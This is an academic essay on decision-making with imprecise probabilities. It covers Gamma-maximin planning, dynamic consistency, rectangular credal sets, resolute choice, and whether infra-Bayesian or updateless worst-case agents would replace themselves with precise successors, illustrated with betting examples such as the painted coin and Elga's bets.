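The theorem concerns plans, and the agent may reconsider its plan after learning something. Grünwald and Halpern give a case where the worst-case plan differs from the choice the agent would make after learning. An agent has to predict whether Y is 0 or 1 after observing X. It knows that Y is 1 with probability ⅔ and knows nothing about how Y is related to X. Before observing X, the worst-case plan is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, which is right with probability ⅔. But after the agent observes X and updates each member of its set, its credence that Y is 1 widens to [0, 1]. Under gamma-maximin, it should then predict by tossing a fair coin.

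Grünwald and Halpern explain the disagreement between the advance plan and the fresh decision by distinguishing two games against a bookie. In one, the bookie picks a probability function from the agent's set before anyone observes X, and the advance plan is optimal. In the other, the bookie picks after X is known, and the fresh decision is optimal. On this view there is no inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game it is playing. But they also point out that real agents usually face no bookie, only their own ignorance, so an agent may be unable to tell which game applies. This weakens the explanation as a defense of deciding afresh.

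The two stages agree if the credal set has a property that Epstein and Schneider call rectangularity. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution made by combining one member's probabilities for the observation with conditional probabilities from any of the members, chosen separately for each possible observation. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, every rule that is optimal after the observation is also optimal in advance, whatever the payoffs. The converse also holds if every member gives every possible observation a positive probability.

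For the painted coin, an agent can make its two stages agree only by ignoring its knowledge that the coin is fair. Every member of its set gives heads a probability of ½. Heads may have a probability as low as 0.1 after agreement and as low as 0.2 after disagreement, but no single member has both, because these figures come from opposite opinions about H. A rectangular set would have to include a function with both, which gives heads an overall probability of only 0.15. An agent that planned with that larger set would decline the ticket at 0.4 even before the toss, and so give up an expected gain of 0.1.

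An agent that plans with its original set buys the ticket whatever the coin shows. This case meets Grünwald and Halpern's general condition for when ignoring an observation is optimal. The condition requires that, for each probability the set allows for the thing at stake, the set also contains a member that gives it that probability and makes it independent of the observation. Here that member is the one that gives H a probability of 0.5, which makes agreement independent of heads. It is also a least favorable prior, as is every other prior that gives H a probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

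In their version of the Monty Hall game, the best advance plan differs both from ignoring the evidence and from updating every prior in the set. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a switch. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both remaining doors hide goats. If switching carries a small cost, the best advance plan is still always to switch. Ignoring which door the host opened leads to staying put, and updating every prior leads to switching a little less than half the time. A precise agent would always switch if it assumed that a host with two goats to choose from was equally likely to open either door, so a single prior reproduces the advance plan.

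An agent that plans with a single prior p* has no reason to abandon its plan, since a plan that is best for p* in advance remains best as the agent updates p*. But the agent has to update the old prior, not pick a new one. In the painted coin case, a prior of 0.5 for H still gives heads a probability of 0.5 after the toss, so the agent buys. If it then looked for a least favorable prior again, it would find one that gives heads at most 0.4, and it would decline.

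### Posteriors that are hard to believe

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, ask whether anyone could accept the opinions that result from updating a least favorable prior. They study a worst-case rule called minimax regret. A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best plan for someone who knew the truth, and the rule selects the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. A plan that is optimal by this rule also has a least favorable prior, and after almost any data that this prior leads one to expect, what the plan prescribes is best according to the updated prior.

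Their main example is a choice between two treatments after a trial that assigned each patient by a fair coin flip. Of 1,000 patients on the old treatment, 550 recovered, and of 100 on the new one, 99 did. The estimated difference is 44 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. The minimax-regret rule still recommends the old treatment, because it compares how far each group's recoveries exceed half the group's size, which is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new one. Lim and Park prove that every least favorable prior for this problem is certain that the true difference is about 2.3 percentage points, in one direction or the other. No data can change that certainty, so the only opinion that justifies the recommendation is one the trial makes wildly implausible.

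The example is extreme, since a fair coin would essentially never assign 1,000 of 1,100 patients to one treatment, and a rule chosen for its performance across all possible trials loses little by making a mistake in a trial that hardly ever happens. Lim and Park find milder cases in real data. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, some men learned how many other men support women working outside the home, and the researchers recorded which men then signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed their wives up, against 1 of the 16 who did not. A conventional test would favor giving the information, but the minimax-regret rule favors withholding it. The rule and the test disagreed in 18 such cases, though 16 of the disagreements appear only at the looser 10% significance level, and some of the subgroups overlap.

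They also consider an official deciding on a policy from two studies, one of them in a population more like the official's own. Under certain assumptions, the minimax-regret rule ignores the other study completely. If the more relevant study finds an effect of −0.05, the rule rejects the policy, even when the other study finds an effect of 5 with a standard error of 1 and effects differ between populations by at most 2, which makes the policy look clearly beneficial.

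These results are evidence against treating a least favorable prior as a belief. They are weaker evidence against worst-case planning with an informative credal set, because minimax regret corresponds to a set that contains every possible prior, including priors that are absurdly certain. An agent with a credal set believes whatever its whole updated set supports, and Lim and Park say that the updated prior need not be what the decision maker believes. But they think that a decision maker who saw the trial's results would abandon the plan, so the plan is not credible unless something holds her to it.

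Their remedy is for the agent to judge plans as it will judge them after seeing the data. The agent assigns a precise distribution to the data it may see, works out the worst case separately after each possible result, and averages these worst cases. It will want to carry out any plan that is best by this standard. For the ticket that the agent may have to buy or sell, however, this standard recommends buying below 0.1 and selling above 0.8. It gives that plan a value of 0.0125 and gives acting on a credence of 0.5 a value of −0.05, because it assumes a probability of 0.1 for H when the agent buys and 0.8 when it sells. Yet every credence in the agent's set gives acting on 0.5 the higher expected value. The remedy suits an agent that can't bind itself, but an agent that can would give up that extra expected value.

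### What the agent gets from a precise successor

A Gamma-maximin agent that expects offers to buy or sell tickets at random prices could build a successor with a prior of 0.5. Under every prior in the builder's set, the successor would earn more than the builder could by judging each offer separately, and no other design guarantees as much. The builder's own rule therefore requires it to build this successor or produce the same behavior some other way. In this case, worst-case planning and adopting a prior lead to the same behavior.

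In the free-guess case, as in the case with the two tickets and the fee, the builder should hand over to a successor with a prior of 0.5 only if it can also decide how the successor breaks ties.

A worst-case plan for one specified problem is therefore best under some prior, though that prior may be only an average of the agent's own. But a plan that is best under that prior need not be a worst-case plan. In a different problem, the agent would want another prior (0.1 instead of 0.5, say, if offers to sell stopped), while a successor would keep the one it was given.

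## Can the agent keep its set of probabilities by committing to a plan?

An agent that wants its best plan carried out could keep its credal set and commit itself to the plan instead of building a precise successor. Whether this works depends on how the agent treats a choice that follows earlier ones.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents

A myopic agent judges each choice by itself when it arrives. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes the option that leads to the results it likes best. Bradley and Steele call this the orthodox approach, and economists also call it consistent planning. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, adopts one that its decision rule permits, and carries it out even where a fresh evaluation would favor something else.

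None of the three changes its credences. The table shows how they fare with Elga's two bets and with the painted coin. Taking both bets guarantees $5. A ticket on heads costs 0.4, and watching the coin land widens the agent's credence in heads (dilation). Looking away is assumed to cost 0.06.

| Agent | Elga's bets, Gamma-maximin | Elga's bets, E-admissibility or maximality | Painted coin, Gamma-maximin |
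|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Refuses both, gets 0 | May refuse both | Watches, then declines the ticket: 0 |
| Sophisticated | Accepts both, gets 5 | May refuse both | Pays to look away, then buys: 0.04 |
| Resolute | Accepts both, gets 5 | Takes A, B or both | Watches and buys anyway: 0.1 |

A resolute agent never refuses both bets, because all three rules exclude that plan. Under E-admissibility or maximality, a sophisticated agent can also avoid refusing both, without committing to a plan, by accepting bet A. But it then gives up the chance to take B alone, which has an expected value of $10 if H has a probability of 0.8, compared with $5 for both bets.

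The sophisticated agent has to know what it will do later, but Mahtani (2016) argues in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that an agent with imprecise credences usually doesn't know this. Suppose your credence that it will rain in London on some distant day is [0.1, 0.8], and someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 if it does. You would pay one cent for the ticket but not 99. At 45 cents you waver, and a passing mood could tip you either way. Even someone who knew all your evidence and preferences could not predict your choice, and neither could you. Bet B is an offer of this kind, so an agent deciding whether to take bet A can't predict whether it will take bet B.

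This objection works well against people and any agent whose rule leaves the later choice open. An agent that applies Gamma-maximin exactly, and knows that it does, can still make the prediction. Mahtani would reply that such an agent no longer shows the wavering that led people to call its credences imprecise. But an agent that never wavered would have just as little evidence about the bag of toothpaste, so wavering seems to be a common symptom of imprecise credences and not part of what they are.

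### The case for being resolute

Edward McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argues that a resolute agent avoids every bad result that a sophisticated agent avoids, and gives up less to do so. In the painted coin case, for example, the sophisticated agent pays 0.06 to protect itself from its own later choice, while the resolute agent keeps the money.

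McClennen considers the objection that a resolution can't bind anyone. On this view, an agent always chooses as if the decision had just started, so someone who sets out to be resolute will end up behaving myopically. Only plans that the agent will carry out would then count as options, and nobody could blame the sophisticated agent for failing to match a plan that wasn't available to it. Whether a resolution can bind depends partly on what the agent is able to do. An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure can presumably remove its ability to reconsider, even if people often can't.

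In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) gives a different reason for keeping to a plan, in defence of agents whose preferences depart from expected utility theory. He argues that a risk such an agent has run, but that did not come about, is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", yet still matters to what the agent should do next. In the painted coin case, buying the ticket whatever the coin shows has an expected value of ½(p − 0.4) + ½(1 − p − 0.4), which is 0.1 whatever the probability p of H. The first term covers the case where the coin and H agree, and the second the case where they disagree. Once the agent sees that they agree, a fresh evaluation counts only p − 0.4, which may be as low as −0.3. An agent of Machina's kind still counts the risk it ran in the other case, so it values the purchase as it did before and does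 not want to depart from its plan.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2009) proposed an updating rule for imprecise agents with the same effect. Under their rule, an agent's valuations after it learns something depend on the plan it judged best beforehand. Rules like this violate a condition that economists call consequentialism (the word means something else in ethics), which requires an agent to ignore the history of its decisions when it chooses. An agent that departs from expected utility theory is usually thought unable to satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, the property that the plan judged best in advance is still judged best when the time comes to act.

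Machina's argument is less helpful for Elga's bets. No uncertainty is resolved between the two offers, and an agent that has refused bet A has only passed up an opportunity, without taking any risk.

### Sally and the second bet

Elga considers the proposal that whenever an agent with imprecise credences acts, it forms a plan that requires its later actions to fit with that act. An agent that refuses bet A would thereby plan to accept bet B. He objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and whose credence in rain is very imprecise. In one situation she refuses bet A and then gets an offer of bet B. In another she gets only the offer of B. The proposal forbids her to refuse B in the first situation but allows it in the second. Yet her beliefs about rain are the same in both situations, and so are the monetary consequences of accepting or refusing B. Elga concludes that the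 same choices about B must be rationally permissible for her in both.

One might answer that in the first situation Sally would be breaking her plan. Elga replies that if Sally dislikes breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, contrary to the description of the case. If she doesn't, a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the proposal that each refusal is rational but refusing both is not, because that too makes Sally's second refusal wrong only because of her first.

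This difficulty can arise wherever an agent has options it can't rank, even if no probabilities are involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses John Broome's example of Abraham, who can't rank obeying God against saving his son. He may reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back when he gets there. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged the trust between himself and his son. Each choice was reasonable, so anyone who thinks Abraham went wrong has to think that his conduct over time matters too. Elga can answer that Sally, unlike Abraham, has no continuing concern except money, and that once she has refused bet A, nothing she does about bet B can get back the sure $5.

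The objection is weaker than it looks for an agent that uses E-admissibility. A plan that is best under one probability stays best as the agent updates that probability, so carrying it out remains E-admissible at every step. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, report a related proof by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another only when the first is better under every probability in its set. If it updates each probability by conditioning, it satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. However, such an agent leaves many pairs of options unranked.

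So when Sally accepts bet B because she planned to, she does something her rule permits anyway. Elga may be right that rationality doesn't require this of her, but a habit of settling open choices by looking at what she has already done is enough, and by her own standards she loses nothing by having it.

Gamma-maximin agents, by contrast, don't need to bind themselves to a plan when facing Elga's bets, because looking ahead is enough. As Mahtani points out, Sally's argument doesn't apply here, since holding A changes what B is worth to the agent. In the painted coin case, however, the agent's rule, applied afresh, forbids the purchase that its plan requires. Elga's question of why the plan should matter is a serious challenge there, and the agent needs either valuations like Machina's or some way of making the purchase before it can reconsider.

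### A precise agent also relies on its past

Elga holds that rational agents must have precise credences, but he doesn't claim that the evidence always permits only one. Suppose Sally makes herself precise by picking a credence of 0.7 in rain, and refuses bet A. When she is offered bet B, her evidence still permits a credence of 0.3. If she picks again and picks 0.3, she will refuse B as well, and will have missed the sure $5 even though her credence was precise each time she chose.

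Elga rules this out by specifying that the agent's opinion of H stays the same between the two offers. But this specification lets an arbitrary earlier choice settle a later one for the precise agent, just as a plan does for the imprecise agent. A rule against picking a new prior without new evidence would also need some explanation. Elga acknowledges in a note that combining exact credences with a choice among them may lead to difficulties, but he doesn't pursue them.

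Elga's side can still reply that an exact credence gives an agent a reason to keep to it at every step. While Sally's credence is 0.7, she expects to gain $7.50 from bet B, so she sees a loss in refusing it or in adopting a different prior first. The imprecise planner sees no such loss in abandoning her plan, so she has to rely on memory or on some device that holds her to it. But only an agent that already has its prior has this advantage. An agent deciding how to redesign itself must install something arbitrary and make it last in either case, and the evidence supports neither a prior of 0.7 nor a plan to take B alone over its rivals.

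### Enlarging the set so that plans hold

A Gamma-maximin agent can avoid the conflict between its plan and its later choices by enlarging its credal set until the set meets Epstein and Schneider's condition of rectangularity. The urn of 90 marbles shows a drawback of enlarging the set. Suppose now that 30 are red, between 15 and 45 are blue, and the rest are yellow. The agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if the marble drawn is blue or yellow. Someone will announce whether the marble is yellow, and if it isn't, the agent may exchange the ticket for one that pays 1 if the marble is red.

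If b is the probability of blue, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + b, which lies between 1/2 and 5/6. After the announcement that the marble isn't yellow, the probability of red is (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + b), which lies between 0.4 and 2/3. For any one value of b, these two probabilities multiply to exactly 1/3, because a higher b raises the first and lowers the second by the same factor.

A rectangular set removes this link. It combines any probability from 1/2 to 5/6 for "not yellow" with any probability from 0.4 to 2/3 for red given "not yellow". The overall probability of red can then be anywhere from 0.2 to 5/9, so the agent has to plan as if the urn could hold anywhere from 18 to 50 red marbles, even though it has counted 30.

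| What the agent does if the marble isn't yellow | Lowest value in advance, original set | Lowest value after the announcement | Lowest value in advance, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its ticket | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Exchanges it for red | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With the original set, the agent plans to keep its ticket but later wants to exchange it. With the rectangular set, it plans to exchange the ticket from the start, so it never changes its mind. But keeping the ticket was worth exactly 2/3 whatever the number of blue marbles, because the uncertainties about blue and yellow canceled out. The agent has given up this hedge for an option that may be worth only 1/2, so by the standards of its original opinion, it has lost something by becoming consistent.

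Bastianello and colleagues work out the smallest enlargement of the set that makes the agent's decisions consistent. They picture the members of the set as experts advising a government on climate policy or an epidemic. If all the experts favor one policy, the government adopts it, and if they disagree, it adopts the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest. To prevent later regret, they add new experts whose opinions mix the original ones', which makes unanimity rarer. They note that relying on a single expert would also make the decisions consistent, but they prefer many opinions because there seems to be no objective way to find the best expert. An imprecise agent has the same reason to hesitate before adopting one of its own priors.

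Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) point out that rectangularity lets a decision-maker evaluate a long problem one stage at a time, working back from the end. This helps an agent with limited computing power. Even without rectangularity, according to *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency*, models with many priors satisfy a weaker form of dynamic consistency when the information only reduces the imprecision. For example, the agent might learn something about the proportions of the unknown colors in the urn, rather than about the marble already drawn.

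The enlarged set also depends on how the agent will learn, so the agent would need a different set if the announcement were about blue instead of yellow. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (2018) objects that restricting what an agent may learn leaves the theory unable to deal with agents that choose their own information. An agent deciding whether to watch the painted coin is choosing its information, and the set that makes its later choice consistent depends on what it decides.

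### Updating by proxy

Gul and Pesendorfer propose an updating rule under which the agent never wants to commit itself to a plan, because it evaluates its options by working backward from the last stage and its later preferences never conflict with its earlier ones. But the agent cares about the order in which uncertainties are resolved.

In their example, the agent wins $1 if a ball drawn from an urn is blue and a fair coin lands heads, or if the ball is green and the coin lands tails. Nobody knows the proportion of blue balls. If the agent sees the ball first, either color leaves it with an even chance of winning, which is worth as much as a $1 bet on a fair coin. If it sees the coin first, it is left with a bet on a color whose probability is unknown, which may be worth less to it. The agent may therefore prefer to see the ball first, although it makes no decisions.

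The rule applies to an agent whose opinion consists of weights attached to sets of possibilities. In the original urn, where nothing is known about the mix of blue and yellow, red has a weight of 1/3 and the pair "blue or yellow" has a weight of 2/3 that the agent doesn't divide. Before learning something that separates blue from yellow, the agent divides the 2/3 in proportion to the number of possibilities on each side. This gives the proxy, in which the events the agent may learn about have exact probabilities. The agent then updates the proxy in the ordinary way. If it learns that the marble isn't yellow, blue has half of the 2/3 and red has its original 1/3, so the agent gives red and blue a probability of 1/2 each.

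An attractive consequence of this rule is that not all news can be bad. If a bet would be worth at most a certain amount after every possible answer, it can't have been worth more than that beforehand. The painted coin breaks this condition for a Gamma-maximin agent, because the ticket looks worse to the agent whatever the coin shows.

The drawback is that the agent got the 1/2 by counting colors, with no evidence about how the 60 marbles were divided. If some bets distinguished light yellow from dark yellow, the 2/3 would be split among three possibilities, blue would get only 2/9, and red would have a probability of 3/5 after the same announcement. An agent that refused to pick a single prior because its evidence didn't justify one would have as much reason to refuse a probability obtained this way. The rule keeps the agent imprecise until it learns something, and may then make it precise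 based on a convention about how to count possibilities.

### A commitment or a precise successor?

For decisions the agent can foresee, committing to a plan guarantees at least as much as becoming precise, because the agent can commit to whatever its precise successor would do. Sometimes a plan guarantees more, because the agent can also choose how to break ties, as in the free-guess case. It can also set different prices for buying and selling tickets on H, whereas a successor that acts on one exact credence will use a single price.

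A successor needs less foresight than a committed agent, since its prior can also settle what to do about offers its builder didn't expect. A committed agent that meets a pair of bets like Elga's that its plan doesn't cover has to use its old rule, and may refuse both. Elga's version of the planning proposal has the agent follow its plan "if nothing unforeseen happens", but the agent has to decide what counts as unforeseen. The commitment does little if any small surprise releases the agent from it, but an agent that is never released may carry out a plan that no probability in its updated set supports.

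An agent needs less foresight if it keeps a record of which probabilities in its set make all its choices so far optimal, and makes each new choice so that at least one probability stays on the record. After it refuses bet A, only probabilities of 0.6 or more remain, so it will accept bet B even if it had no warning that B was coming. If it then declines a ticket on H at 0.75, the record runs from 0.6 to 0.75. If the agent follows this rule and its choices affect only their own payoffs, no other sequence of choices could have been better under every probability in the set.

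The range in the agent's record may eventually shrink almost to a point, and the agent will then bet on H just as a precise agent would, but its credence in H remains [0.1, 0.8]. This difference matters in Mahtani's example, where an agent accepts bets on rain at 50 and 51 cents. Five minutes later, because the betting slips have blown away, the bookmaker cancels the bets and offers them again. If the agent had narrowed its credences to fit its first answer, it would have to accept the 50-cent bet, though it has learned nothing about rain. An agent that keeps a record can delete the canceled bets from it and choose freely.

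Keeping a record protects the agent from refusing a sure gain, but it doesn't limit how badly the agent may do. If the agent has refused A, it must take B alone, and B's expected value may be as low as −$7.50 by the agent's own credences. A Gamma-maximin agent that wants the guaranteed $5 has to expect the offer of B before it answers about A.

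## Are infra-Bayesian and updateless worst-case agents stable under reflection?

A Gamma-maximin agent that commits itself to buying the ticket on the painted coin has to resist its own decision rule, under which it would decline once the coin has landed. If the rule gave the same answer before and after, the agent would have nothing to resist. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps the answer the same by changing what the agent remembers when it learns something. An updateless agent keeps it the same by choosing a complete plan from its prior opinions and never reevaluating its options.

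### Beliefs that leave part of the world open

Guarantees that a precise agent will learn usually assume that one of its hypotheses is true. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) find this implausible in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. If all its hypotheses are false, a precise agent can become confident in one that badly misleads it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be partial. For example, it may specify that every even-numbered digit in a sequence comes from a fair coin and leave the odd-numbered digits open. The probability functions that fit such a hypothesis form a closed, convex credal set. Gelb (2025) develops the theory for sets of this kind in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

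The agent judges each hypothesis by its worst case, but it can weigh several hypotheses against each other with ordinary probabilities. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, a plan s is worth

Σ wᵢ · (min over p in Cᵢ of V(s, p)).

This makes the agent less pessimistic than a pure worst-case planner. Suppose it gives 95% probability to a hypothesis on which a game of chance works normally, and 5% to one on which anything may happen, including a meteor strike. Every plan has the same worst case under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis has no effect on the agent's choice. Kosoy summarizes this by saying that the agent assumes the worst only about what it could never find out.

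A credal set doesn't record everything the agent needs when it learns. If one member gave the evidence a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, conditioning each separately puts them back on an equal footing, although the evidence counts heavily against the second. Separate conditioning also discards how well each member expected the agent to do if the evidence had turned out differently. Infra-Bayesian beliefs keep both pieces of information. Each element of the set consists of a measure λμ, which is a probability function μ multiplied by a scale λ, and a constant b. It gives a return f the value

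λ · E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent values f at the lowest such figure in the set. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

### Updating on the painted coin

Suppose the agent learns that an event L has happened, and let g be the return that its plan would have brought in if L had not happened. The rule, as Aryal and colleagues write it, is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

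The new measure μL is the part of μ on which L is true, not rescaled to a total of 1. The factor 1 − L picks out the possibilities the agent has just ruled out, and the rule adds their contribution to the plan's expected return under μ, μ((1 − L)g), to the constant. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a certain return of 0 is worth 0 and a certain return of 1 is worth 1.

In the painted coin case, the agent plans to buy the ticket on heads for 0.4 whatever the coin shows. It then learns that X (the coin landing heads) and H agree, an event with probability ½ under every member of its set. If they had disagreed, the ticket's expected profit would have been 0.6 − p, where p is the member's probability of H, so the constant for each member is ½(0.6 − p).

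| Probability of H | Expected profit from buying, judged after agreement alone | Constant from the other branch | Total if it buys | Total if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Buying has a total value of ½(p − 0.4) + ½(0.6 − p) = 0.1 under every probability. Declining has a worst case of −0.1, so the agent buys, as it planned. Without the constants it would have declined, as the Gamma-maximin agent did earlier. The constants work as a hedge because the members that give the ticket a low expected value after agreement are the ones that gave it a high expected value after disagreement.

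Kosoy regards the infra-Bayesian update rule as equivalent to one in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), which sets out several ways of updating for agents without a unique prior. Their version uses rankings of acts instead of measures and constants. To compare two acts after learning L, the agent replaces both with the same third act wherever L is false, then compares the results using its original ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler also define a maximum likelihood rule, under which the agent keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions those. That rule wouldn't help here. Every prior gave agreement a probability of ½, so the agent would keep them all, its credence in heads would dilate, and it would decline. Kosoy sees the novelty of infra-Bayesianism in combining imprecise probability with the theory of agents that learn by acting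 and receiving rewards.

### What the consistency result guarantees

Kosoy and Appel require their rule to be dynamically consistent. They prove an equation from which this follows for any two plans that differ only in what the agent does after L:

value of the whole plan = c + k · (value of what the agent does after L, by its updated beliefs).

The numbers c and k depend on the original beliefs and on g, but not on what the agent does after L. If k is positive, the agent ranks such plans the same way before and after it updates.

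The theory measures returns on a scale from 0 to 1, so to check the equation on the painted coin we can add 0.4 to every payoff. A winning ticket then returns 1, a losing one returns 0, and declining returns 0.4. Here c is 0.1 and k is 0.5. Under the updated beliefs, buying is worth 0.8 and declining 0.4, so the whole plan is worth 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 if it includes buying and 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 if it includes declining. Subtracting the added 0.4 gives 0.1 and −0.1 again.

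The result holds only if utility is bounded and k is not zero. If nothing that could follow the observation would change the worst case, k is zero and the agent can't update, much as a precise agent can't condition on an event it gave probability zero.

A more serious limitation is that the equation takes what the agent does on the other branch as given. Suppose the agent assumed that it would have declined after disagreement. Every constant would then be 0, buying after agreement would have a worst case of −0.15, and the agent would decline. The same reasoning would lead it to decline after disagreement, so the two choices would be consistent and the agent would end up with 0 instead of 0.1. An agent can use the update rule to keep to a good plan it already has, but it won't find that plan with the rule if it considers one branch at a time.

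The constants can also mislead an agent that meets something it didn't foresee. Suppose it planned to buy at 0.4 on both branches, learns that X and H agree, and then hears that the price has risen to 0.7. Buying now has a total value of 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, whatever the probability of H, while declining still has a worst case of −0.1. So the agent buys, as it would at any price below 0.8. If it had foreseen the higher price, it would have planned not to buy on either branch. It is paying to offset a possible loss on a branch that it knows did not occur, which is the kind of behavior Elga objected to in Sally. I think the objection is strong here, because the agent can no longer justify the purchase as part of the best plan it could have made.

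Updated beliefs of this kind also depend on the agent's payoffs. If two agents have the same evidence and the same credal set, but only one would have bought after disagreement, their constants after agreement will differ. It therefore seems better to read the constants as a record of the agent's plan. The agent's opinion about heads is still the interval [0.1, 0.8].

### Choosing the whole plan once

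An updateless agent does not update on what it observes. It compares complete plans using its prior credal set, adopts the one with the highest worst case, and then does what that plan prescribes for the observation it makes. It behaves like the resolute agent, but unlike the resolute agent, it never has to override a new evaluation that favors a different action, because it only evaluates whole plans. In the painted coin example, it buys after agreement because buying on both branches is still the best plan.

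An updateless worst-case agent gains nothing, by its own standard, from a precise successor. Let W(s) be the lowest expected utility of plan s over the agent's credal set, and let s* be the plan with the highest W. Any successor will carry out some plan s′, which the agent already compared with s* when it made its choice, so W(s′) can't exceed W(s*) however the successor thinks. The same argument works for an infra-Bayesian agent that weighs several credal sets, because that agent also assigns every plan a single value and picks the one with the highest value.

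The argument assumes that the agent could carry out any plan a successor could, including plans that randomize. Under a worst-case rule, choosing among plans at random can be worth more than following the best of them, as in the free guess about H. If an agent could make only definite guesses but could toss a coin to choose between a successor that always guesses H and one that always guesses not-H, it would replace itself. Kosoy and Appel's agents follow deterministic plans. They treat a random number generator as part of the environment and need not assume that it is fair. An agent that trusts the generator enough to choose its successor with it could also use it to make the guess, and would have no reason to change.

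If a successor guarantees exactly as much as s*, the agent is indifferent between becoming that successor and staying as it is. In the painted coin case, for example, a precise successor with a prior of 0.5 for H makes the same purchases. Because a worst-case rule ranks all plans, the smallest reward for changing would make the agent change, and the smallest fee would make it stay. The updateless agent is therefore stable in the sense that it sees no reason to change, but not in the stricter sense that it would only build agents that think as it does.

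The indifference often disappears when the agent expects more kinds of decision. Suppose it will face the painted coin and also get the free guess about H. Its own best plan guarantees 0.1 from the ticket and a 0.5 chance of winning 1 from the guess, for a total of 0.6. A successor with a prior of 0.55 buys the ticket on both branches but always guesses H, which guarantees only 0.1 from the ticket and 0.1 from the guess, so the agent would strictly prefer to stay as it is. A successor with a prior of 0.5 would match the 0.6 only if the agent also built it to toss a coin for the guess.

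Choosing whole plans also matters when someone else predicts what the agent will do. Aryal and colleagues test their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem in which a visible box holds 1, and a closed box holds 10 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the visible one. If the predictor is right with probability α, leaving the visible box is worth 10α and taking both is worth 11 − 10α. Their agent leaves it when α is above 0.55, where that plan is worth more. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the two plans are worth 9 and 2. A successor that treated the contents of the boxes as already fixed would take both, so the agent has good reason not to build one. But that reason doesn't depend on whether the agent is precise, since a precise agent that chose among whole plans would also leave the visible box.

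### What learning agents show so far

Kosoy defends worst-case choice by pointing to a guarantee it makes possible. If the agent's partial hypotheses are learnable and it cares enough about the distant future, it will earn at least close to what any true hypothesis among them guarantees, even though none of them describes the world completely. Gelb generalizes the standard notions of regret and learnability to this setting.

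Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It can store a set of beliefs as a short list of corner points, because its update rule maps straight lines to straight lines and so never creates new corners. When the set had a single element, the agent made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test environments. The researchers did not let any agent redesign itself, but some comparisons show which precise agents the infra-Bayesian agent could become without loss.

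In one test the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets the probabilities each time. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It may win less than it would have on the first machine, but it doesn't switch however often the first one pays. The precise agents that do badly in this test have priors concentrated on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a precise agent with a uniform prior would also always play the second machine. The infra-Bayesian agent would therefore be indifferent to being replaced by that agent.

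In another test, one of two machines pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better machine also sometimes makes the player lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each precise agent starts with a probability for it.

| World | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky with probability 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
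| Risky with probability 0.99 | Precise, prior 0.99 for risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| Risky with probability 0.99 | Precise, prior 0.01 for risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| Risky with probability 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| Risky with probability 0.01 | Precise, prior 0.01 for risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When the world is probably risky, a precise agent that strongly suspects this does as well as the infra-Bayesian one. An agent that plans for the worst would not object to becoming that precise agent, but it would refuse to become the agent in the third row. If the world is probably safe, this refusal leaves it with a median regret about a hundred times that of the precise agent (last two rows). The agent can't count this against its design, because it doesn't assign a probability to the world being safe. The experiments cover only small problems in which no choice affects what the agent will face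 next, and the infra-Bayesian agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

### Soares's objections and the updateless reply

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares rejects Gamma-maximin as a general rule for choice, partly because it is less cautious than it seems. In his example, an agent must open drawer A or drawer B of a box, without knowing which of two boxes it has. Most people would open drawer B, which wins either $2 or $10. The worst-case agent assumes it has the first box, which is the worse one, and opens drawer A, because in that box drawer A has the higher expected value even though it loses $1,000 99% of the time. The agent is pessimistic about which box it has, but it gambles on the contents just as a precise agent would. Soares concludes that caution should come from the utilities an agent assigns to losses.

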